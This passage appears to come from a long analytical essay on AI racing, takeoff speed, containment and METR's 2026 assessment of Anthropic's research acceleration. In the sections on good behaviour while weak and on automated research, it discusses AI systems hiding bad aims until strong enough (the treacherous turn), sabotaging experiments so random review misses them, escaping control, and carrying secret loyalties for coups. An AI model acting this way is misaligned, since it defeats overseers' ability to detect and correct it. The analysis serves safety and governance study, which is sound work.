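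Only a severe limit would gain that much time. If the companies cut research from 50% of their computing power to 25%, takeoff would last about 22 months instead of 18. The gain is small because they would keep buying chips in the meantime, and because halving the computing power used for research cuts its speed by less than half.

In Gan's model, open publication would also end the race. If every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear all the extra danger that its research created. The companies would then slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. This is a weak argument for publishing the weights of an AGI, because real releases come late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read them too. But sharing methods could still reduce racing, a benefit that people tend to overlook when they argue about misuse.

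People may also race for reasons that these calculations leave out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices immediately brought faster progress and more money, but participants who made them added to their own risk, which could reach 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants' early choices, their opponents' behaviour and the fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, so a taste for risk didn't fully explain them. The game is weak evidence about a disaster that would affect everyone, because each player bore the risk of their own choices, though if anything people should be more careful under those conditions.

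*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the claim that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the dangers, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If this is right, the problem is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where restraint is possible but each side needs a reason to expect it from the other. A government that announces it has to win the race gives the other side less reason to expect restraint.

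### When every project has to keep control

If five projects build AGI and each has a 90% chance of keeping its system under control, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, assuming the outcomes are independent. With ten projects, it is about 35%. For a 90% chance that all five succeed, each would need about a 98% chance.

A high average can hide one bad project. If four projects each have a 97% chance of success and the fifth has 60%, the average is still close to 90%, but the chance that all five succeed is only about 53%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. In this case, better security that raised one of the stronger projects from 97% to 99% would hardly help, while raising the weakest to 90% would increase the chance that all five succeed to about 80%.

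The projects' chances of keeping control are unlikely to be independent. The leading companies train their models in similar ways, read the same research and hire from one another, so a hidden flaw in a common method could affect all of them. Suppose there is an 8% chance of a flaw that defeats everyone's controls, and that without such a flaw each project independently has a 97.8% chance of keeping control. Each project's overall chance is still 90%, but the chance that all five keep control rises to about 82%.

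The chance that all five fail rises much more, from 1 in 100,000 if they are independent to at least 8% if they might share the flaw. Which chance matters more, that of any failure or that of all five failing, depends on what happens after a single failure. If one uncontrolled AGI is enough for a catastrophe, it is better for the failures to happen together, because that makes it more likely that no project fails. If the other four projects could contain the fifth system, it is better for the projects to use different methods, so that some of them still work.

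One project's failure could also make others more or less likely. A company that hears that a rival's system has escaped might tighten its own controls, or it might hurry to get its own system working on defence. If each of five projects has a 90% chance of keeping control, the chance that all five do can be anywhere from 50%, if no two ever fail together, to 90%, if they always fail together. Even the top of that range is no better than the chance for a single project.

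### One project or many

An obvious response is to have only one project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, considers whether the United States and its allies should combine their efforts.

A single Western project would have no Western rivals to race. But teams inside it might still compete, and regulation could slow several projects without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies examine each other's systems and want to look more responsible than their rivals. In 2026, disclosures by other companies helped OpenAI and Anthropic find their own failures, and a project with no rivals couldn't count on such disclosures.

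The effect on China is harder to predict. If the West pooled its chips, it might get further ahead and be able to pause for longer. If its lead grew from seven months to twelve, it could spend the extra five months on safety and still be seven months ahead. But China might merge its own projects in response, leaving the gap unchanged, or try to slow the West down, perhaps by blockading Taiwan. It would also be hard to pause a project at the important moment if politicians had founded it to beat China, however far ahead it was.

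It isn't clear that one project would be safer from theft either. It would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but would attract earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought thinks merging the projects would be more likely to keep the weights from criminals than from China.

The strongest argument against a single project is the power it would give to whoever ran it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), also from Forethought, examines this risk. People who want to seize a country illegally have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI might do enough of their work to make their cooperation unnecessary. The paper describes three dangers: leaders could have AI systems built to obey them personally, someone could give systems secret loyalties, and a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

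These dangers get worse when developers solve the problem of control, because a small group planning a coup would want an AI that reliably does what its makers intend. People who argue for early control usually treat "the developers" as one person with decent aims. If there are several projects, people outside any one of them have comparable systems, and experts elsewhere can look for hidden loyalties. With a single project, the public would have to rely on rules that the project might ignore once it was powerful enough.

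Forethought's best guess is that a single project would be worse overall because it would concentrate power, but it stresses that this is very uncertain. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do, and acknowledges that this affects its conclusion. Suppose a merger would cut the chance of losing control by a fifth but add five percentage points to the chance of a coup. The merger would lower the chance of losing control by two points if that chance is 10% and by ten points if it is 50%, so the reduction would exceed the added risk of a coup only in the second case. People who disagree only about how likely we are to lose control could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to merge.

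There are options in between. A central project could do only the pretraining and safety testing, then let private companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Several projects could continue but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Or a rule could require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best model. This would limit the leader's power, but it would put capable models on more computers that thieves could attack. Requiring approval seems better for security, because it restrains every project without creating more copies.

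Governments could also build AGI jointly, much as Good wanted one machine under the United Nations. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how such a project might work, though it was published unfinished and Forethought doesn't plan to continue it. A joint project could end the race between the United States and China if both took part, and each government would have reason to watch the other, but they would first have to trust each other enough to begin.

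### The 2026 attempts to slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh use the exchange to show that each company might want to slow down only if its rivals did the same.

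In September Amodei publicly called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Fudenberg and Koh report these events, as well as critics' worry that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already leading.

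The critics have a point, since a rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve the leaders' advantage. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in the equilibrium where firms keep pace with safety research, a firm that is behind continues at full speed, while the leader eventually slows down or pauses until its rival catches up. A leader that follows this strategy gives up its lead, which companies find much harder to promise than a general slowdown. The strategy would also leave more projects with equally capable systems.

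OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29. They promised to control and audit the safety of their systems in four layers, but the accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan argues that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains just as much from speeding up.

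The audits could still reduce risk by making companies work harder on safety. But in Gan's example, requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. One company slowing down alone would achieve much less than the common rule, since its rivals would slow down too, but by less. This suggests that voluntary steps such as Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model will achieve much less unless other companies match them.

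An agreement on speed would also have to be checked, which means finding out what companies are training and using internally. Racing makes this harder because it encourages secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out. METR's reviews of Anthropic are an early example of how outsiders might check compliance, although Anthropic's redactions kept rivals from seeing much of the evidence.

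## How much time early control buys

The argument's sixth premise is that takeoff is slow enough for people to observe the system and correct it. Guarding the weights and restricting network access give developers time, but that time helps only if they notice and fix problems before the system becomes too capable for them to check. How long they have depends on how fast the system improves and whether that speed is increasing.

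### A margin of three doublings

Suppose a developer can check its systems reliably until they are eight times as capable as they are now, and capability doubles every four months. Eight times is three doublings, so the developer has twelve months. But if its systems speed up the research so that each doubling takes half as long as the last, three doublings take 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 months. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure capability this precisely.

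Suppose something goes wrong at the start. The developers take three months to notice, as Anthropic did in 2026, and another five to find the cause, retrain the system and test it again. At the steady pace they finish with four months to spare, but at the increasing pace they finish a month too late. If the trouble starts only after the first doubling, they have eight months left at the steady pace, which is just enough. At the increasing pace they have three months, which is only long enough to notice the problem.

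When progress accelerates like this, better tests add little time. A developer that could check systems sixteen times as capable, instead of eight, would gain four months at the steady pace but only two weeks at the accelerating one. No matter how good the tests became, the total time would stay below eight months, because each doubling adds half as much time as the one before.

Stopping the improvement helps much more. If the developers pause as soon as they notice, the five months of repairs no longer use up the margin, so they have the full seven months to notice. This is a good reason to value control of environment even when it is incomplete. But a developer that is seven weeks ahead and pauses for five months will probably lose its lead to rivals that keep going, so it will want strong evidence before pausing.

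AI could also make checking faster. If monitoring systems improve as quickly as the systems they watch, the developer's margin may grow along with the danger. People might then be the slow part, since they have to decide whether an alert is real and what to do about it.

### A small step across a threshold

"Safe Baby AGI" (Bieger and colleagues) relies on the claim that an AI would not become dangerous in a single step. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already offered the first nuclear reactor as a counterexample in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Enrico Fermi's team started the reactor in Chicago in December 1942, after stacking layers of graphite and uranium for about two weeks. Most of the layers changed little, but near the end the pile crossed the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction.

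When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is below 1, every chain dies out, and one split leads to 1/(1 − k) splits in total, which is 100 if k is 0.99 and 1,000 if k is 0.999. If k is above 1, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes. At that rate it would grow a thousandfold in 20 minutes.

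Yudkowsky thought AI might cross a similar threshold when it became good enough at improving itself. A small addition, no bigger than many earlier ones that had made little difference, could then allow it to keep improving without human help.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects danger to grow in proportion to effort, but a weaker one to Bieger and colleagues, because the reaction still needed many doublings to become dangerous, and the physicists could have stopped it during any of them. They had also built the pile deliberately to start a chain reaction, measured the neutrons as they added layers, and predicted roughly how many layers they would need. They controlled the reaction with rods that absorbed neutrons, and ended it by putting the rods back in.

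They also benefited from a natural delay. About 0.65% of the neutrons from splitting uranium-235 emerge seconds after the rest. Because k exceeded 1 by less than this fraction, the reaction couldn't grow without the late neutrons, which slowed its growth. If all the neutrons had emerged at once, the reaction would have doubled in roughly a second, too fast for anyone to move a rod by hand.

The physicists could therefore measure how close they were to the threshold and use theory to predict when they would cross it, and they understood the delay. AI developers can forecast a model's loss, but they have no equally reliable way to tell how close they are to self-sustaining improvement.

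### When each improvement speeds up the next

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth examine the nearest equivalent of k in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose AI does all the research on improving AI software, and the number of chips stays the same. Each time the software becomes twice as good, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. But discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out.

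Let r be the number of times the software doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of the software then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, while research gets done twice as fast. So

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so progress accelerates without further help from people or extra chips. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer. The table applies the formula to the invented developer, whose first doubling takes four months.

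| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 28 months |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 12 months |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 8.8 months |
| 4 | 1.19 times | 0.59 times | 7.8 months |

The seven-month example, where the time halves at every step, is the extreme case in which discoveries don't get any harder. In this model the developer always has more than seven months, no matter how high r is. But the formula doesn't determine how long the first doubling takes. If full automation suddenly gave a company ten times as much research, that doubling might take weeks, and the developer would have little time to react even if r were low.

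Davidson and Eth considered it plausible that r is above 1, but their evidence comes from research done by people, and r could fall as software approaches the best that the chips allow. Research also needs experiments, which require chips, so doubling the number of AI researchers may not double the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models the feedback between AI progress and AI research. They also ask whether this feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

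### Where a fast takeoff might slow down

Even a very intelligent system may have to wait for the world. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, divides a fast catastrophe into six conditions, where "fast" means from minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs already or lacks some of it.
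3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns its knowledge into control over something that can cause a catastrophe.
5. That knowledge and control together are enough to cause one.
6. It quickly misuses them.

If any necessary condition fails, this fast route to catastrophe fails too, though a slower one may remain. Luuk describes three ways the chain might play out. A dangerous machine might already exist behind a weak barrier that the system would only need to get past. The system might do everything it needs to on computers, where it can learn and act quickly. Or it might have to invent something physical, such as a new biological technology, and wait for experiments. Luuk thinks the fast route fails in the last case, however intelligent the system is.

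His model treats intelligence as skill in choosing which ideas to test. Suppose a researcher picks the best available idea with probability b and otherwise picks at random, and a fraction q of the ideas would work. The chance of picking a useful one is

b + (1 − b)q

If b is 0.1 for a person and 0.9 for an AI, and only 1% of ideas would work, the AI finds useful ideas about 8.3 times as fast. If half the ideas would work, it is only 1.7 times as fast, because the person often succeeds by luck. The AI's advantage cannot exceed the ratio of its b to the person's, which is 9 here.

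Luuk also simulated agents working through a set of possible discoveries, some of which depended on earlier ones. When each test took 100 times as long, to represent physical experiments, even an agent that chose ideas perfectly needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. In the digital case, adding steps that required authorization reduced a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold, because a fixed delay takes up a larger share of a fast agent's total time.

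The ceiling of 9 depends heavily on how Luuk defines intelligence. A real system might design better experiments, learn more from each result, or run a thousand tests at once, and the formula includes none of these. If the person's b were 0.001, the formula would allow an advantage of up to 900. The general point about waiting is more convincing, but waiting protects people less from takeoff itself than from what might follow, because AI research is mostly digital and Luuk accepts that these bottlenecks are weaker for purely digital work. He recommends limiting what systems may do and what they can find out, and making dangerous actions depend on slow physical steps.

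### What containment can do

Developers can also try to keep the system contained. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, show where containment fits by using a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out which combinations of failures would cause an accident. At the top of theirs is a catastrophe caused by an AI that has improved itself to far beyond human intelligence. It requires all of these:

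- superintelligence can come from AI that improves itself
- people build an AI capable of starting the process
- containment fails
- people fail to give the AI safe goals
- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals

Preventing any one of Barrett and Baum's six conditions prevents the catastrophe. The optimistic case for early control also depends on six claims, so each side can make the other's conclusion look unlikely by multiplying probabilities. If each condition and each claim had an independent 80% chance, catastrophe and early control would each have a 26% chance. A more useful question is which conditions people can change, and how long that would take.

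Barrett and Baum use "containment" to mean anything that stops an AI from gaining a decisive advantage over people. This could involve preventing self-improvement from starting or continuing, confining the AI, using other AIs to hold it back, or improving people's abilities so that they can keep up. How well each measure works depends heavily on the speed of takeoff.

| Measure | If takeoff lasts days | If takeoff lasts years |
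|---|---|---|
| Limits on self-improvement | Must be in place before it starts | Developers can pause between generations |
| Confinement | Must hold without repairs against a rapidly improving system | Developers can find and fix weaknesses, if the system doesn't exploit them first |
| Other AIs holding it back | They may fall behind before they can act | Several systems may remain closely matched |
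| Improving human abilities | Probably far too slow | Possible, if the technology arrives in time |

In a fast takeoff, containment therefore consists almost entirely of measures developers took beforehand. Barrett and Baum also note that the first AI may gain a lasting advantage, in which case it would have to be the one to hold back later AIs. Its developers would have to design it to do this, and they would need control of its behaviour before it became powerful.

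A slow takeoff gives developers a chance to learn from failures, if the failures are visible and people survive them. Limits on self-improvement look especially valuable because they can turn a fast takeoff into a slow one. They also put a company at the greatest disadvantage, since it would give up progress that its rivals were still making.

### Good behaviour while weak

Developers may also observe a young system carefully and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with bad aims cooperates while it is weak because misbehaving would get it changed or switched off. Once it is strong enough to succeed, it stops cooperating. Years of good behaviour would then be poor evidence about what it would do with more power.

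How much developers learn when a system passes all their tests depends on how well it could hide bad aims. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that their system has bad aims, and a system with good aims would pass 99% of the time. If a system with bad aims could hide them well enough to pass 95% of the time, a pass would lower the chance of bad aims only to about 19%. If it hid them poorly and passed only 10% of the time, a pass would lower the chance to about 2.5%.

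"Safe Baby AGI" is most convincing here, because Bieger and colleagues had in mind a system too immature to hide anything. Observation is most informative while a system is capable enough to reveal its tendencies but not to conceal them. However, a system's aims can change with further training, so good behaviour during that period is weaker evidence about later versions. Some temptations also don't arise until a system has more power, so watching it fix a spreadsheet can't show how it would behave in control of a data centre.

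In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether people would correct failures. He expects weaker systems to give some warning, and people do respond to warnings. Even if AI systems had already sought power in ways that caused enormous damage, he gives only a 40% chance that this would grow until people permanently lost power.

That estimate leaves a lot of room for early control to work, but developers have to fix the cause of a failure. Training a model until it passes a test may only teach it to pass that test. The incidents of 2026 gave developers practice, but on easier cases than Bostrom had in mind, because the models made no serious attempt to hide.

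### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 METR, an outside group, got an unusually detailed look at how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, a leading company. Its staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

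In an assessment published on November 5, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR estimated that benchmark scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that rate, one year brings about as much progress as two years did earlier. The estimate depends on which models METR counts and how it treats the difficulty of the tests.

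| Estimate | Speed compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without its newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| The team's overall judgement | About 2 times |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how hard the test questions are, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

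The 1.4 figure is harder to interpret. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tuned its models to benchmarks less than other developers did. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

The 1.7 figure comes from Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. People who follow only public releases would therefore have seen less of the acceleration. Brinsa adds that the newer models made a lasting change in pace look more plausible than a single jump.

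#### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, though it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI contributed 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have moved about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's contribution.

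The 80% figure is a judgement, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed about it. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, but with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

In informal polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was twice the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave the polls very little weight. Staff answered quickly, by clicking an emoji, and making one person faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Even if the answers were accurate, they could fit METR's estimate. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would go about twice as fast.

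METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in computing power, data or research methods that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But it wasn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. It could also have overestimated the acceleration, because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could have underestimated it if further automation was about to speed up research even more.

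Even if r is not above 1, a company's pace could double when AI takes over the easy parts of research, then slow again as the remaining parts get harder. To find out whether r is above 1, METR would need to check whether successive gains keep arriving sooner while the contributions of people and computing power stay the same. But a doubled pace already affects oversight. If a failure goes unnoticed for three months, the company now makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in six.

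METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report partly for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before it could do all the research itself. The November estimate suggests this omission was serious. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure in public models.

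#### What Anthropic withheld

Because of Anthropic's redactions, METR could not publish estimates of improvements in research methods, details of the bottlenecks, or Anthropic's forecasts for future models. METR worked only from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

Bot Mutiny also reports that, partway through the assessment, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of its team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the process. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. But METR depends on the companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access.

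Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, but Anthropic could still give the evidence to a second group of outside experts under the same rules.

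Anthropic's public account was less alarming than its private one, which strengthens the case for outside access. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic had publicly put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, but said in the private version that it was plausible the overall figure exceeded two.

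Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* treats METR's findings as further evidence of a very short takeoff and suggests that Congress should demand the full report. METR's estimate didn't surprise him, but it did surprise others, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz is right that people who had expected little acceleration should take the estimate seriously. But his suggestion that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away extrapolates from a short trend, and the low end of METR's range is consistent with hardly any acceleration.

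### Control when AI does the research

People still direct AI research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and doesn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though they described early signs that it might soon. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

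OpenAI and Anthropic are planning for this. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast its research was going and take new steps on safety and security. He also said that METR's work showed why it was a good idea to have outside evaluators work inside the company.

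Mowshowitz thinks a takeoff this fast would probably go very badly and that people could still stop the companies. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump oppose a slowdown. Evaluators would help outsiders find out what is happening, but wouldn't by themselves give anyone the power to stop it.

Developers could keep formal authority over automated research while losing much of their practical control. Suppose AI systems write the practice tasks, choose the rewards and select the training data for the next model, and a person approves the final plan. The company could still reject the plan, but if nobody has time to understand it, the approval does little more than record who was responsible. The AI systems would make most of the choices that give developers control of inputs. If they also set up the computers and permissions for experiments, they would make many of the choices about the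 environment too.

Reviewing a random sample of experiments can help people catch sabotage. Suppose AI systems run 10,000 experiments a day and people can review 1,000 of them. A single sabotaged experiment has a 10% chance of being reviewed. If the same kind of sabotage appears in 20 experiments, there is an 88% chance that people will review at least one, though they still have to recognize the sabotage. Random checks are therefore much better at finding repeated sabotage than at finding a rare, well-chosen act. Developers could use AI to review the rest, but an AI reviewer trained the same way as the AI researcher might have the same faults.

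People could instead keep a few important decisions for themselves, such as which rewards to use, when to start a large training run and what access a new model gets. With so few decisions, they can study each one properly. This resembles Luuk's authorization steps and seems a more realistic way to keep control than asking people to follow every experiment.

Careful human review adds proportionally more delay as AI speeds up research. Suppose a round of research takes ten days and review adds two, making the round 20% longer. If AI cuts the research to one day, the same review triples the length of the round, so a company that keeps it takes three days to do what a less careful rival does in one.
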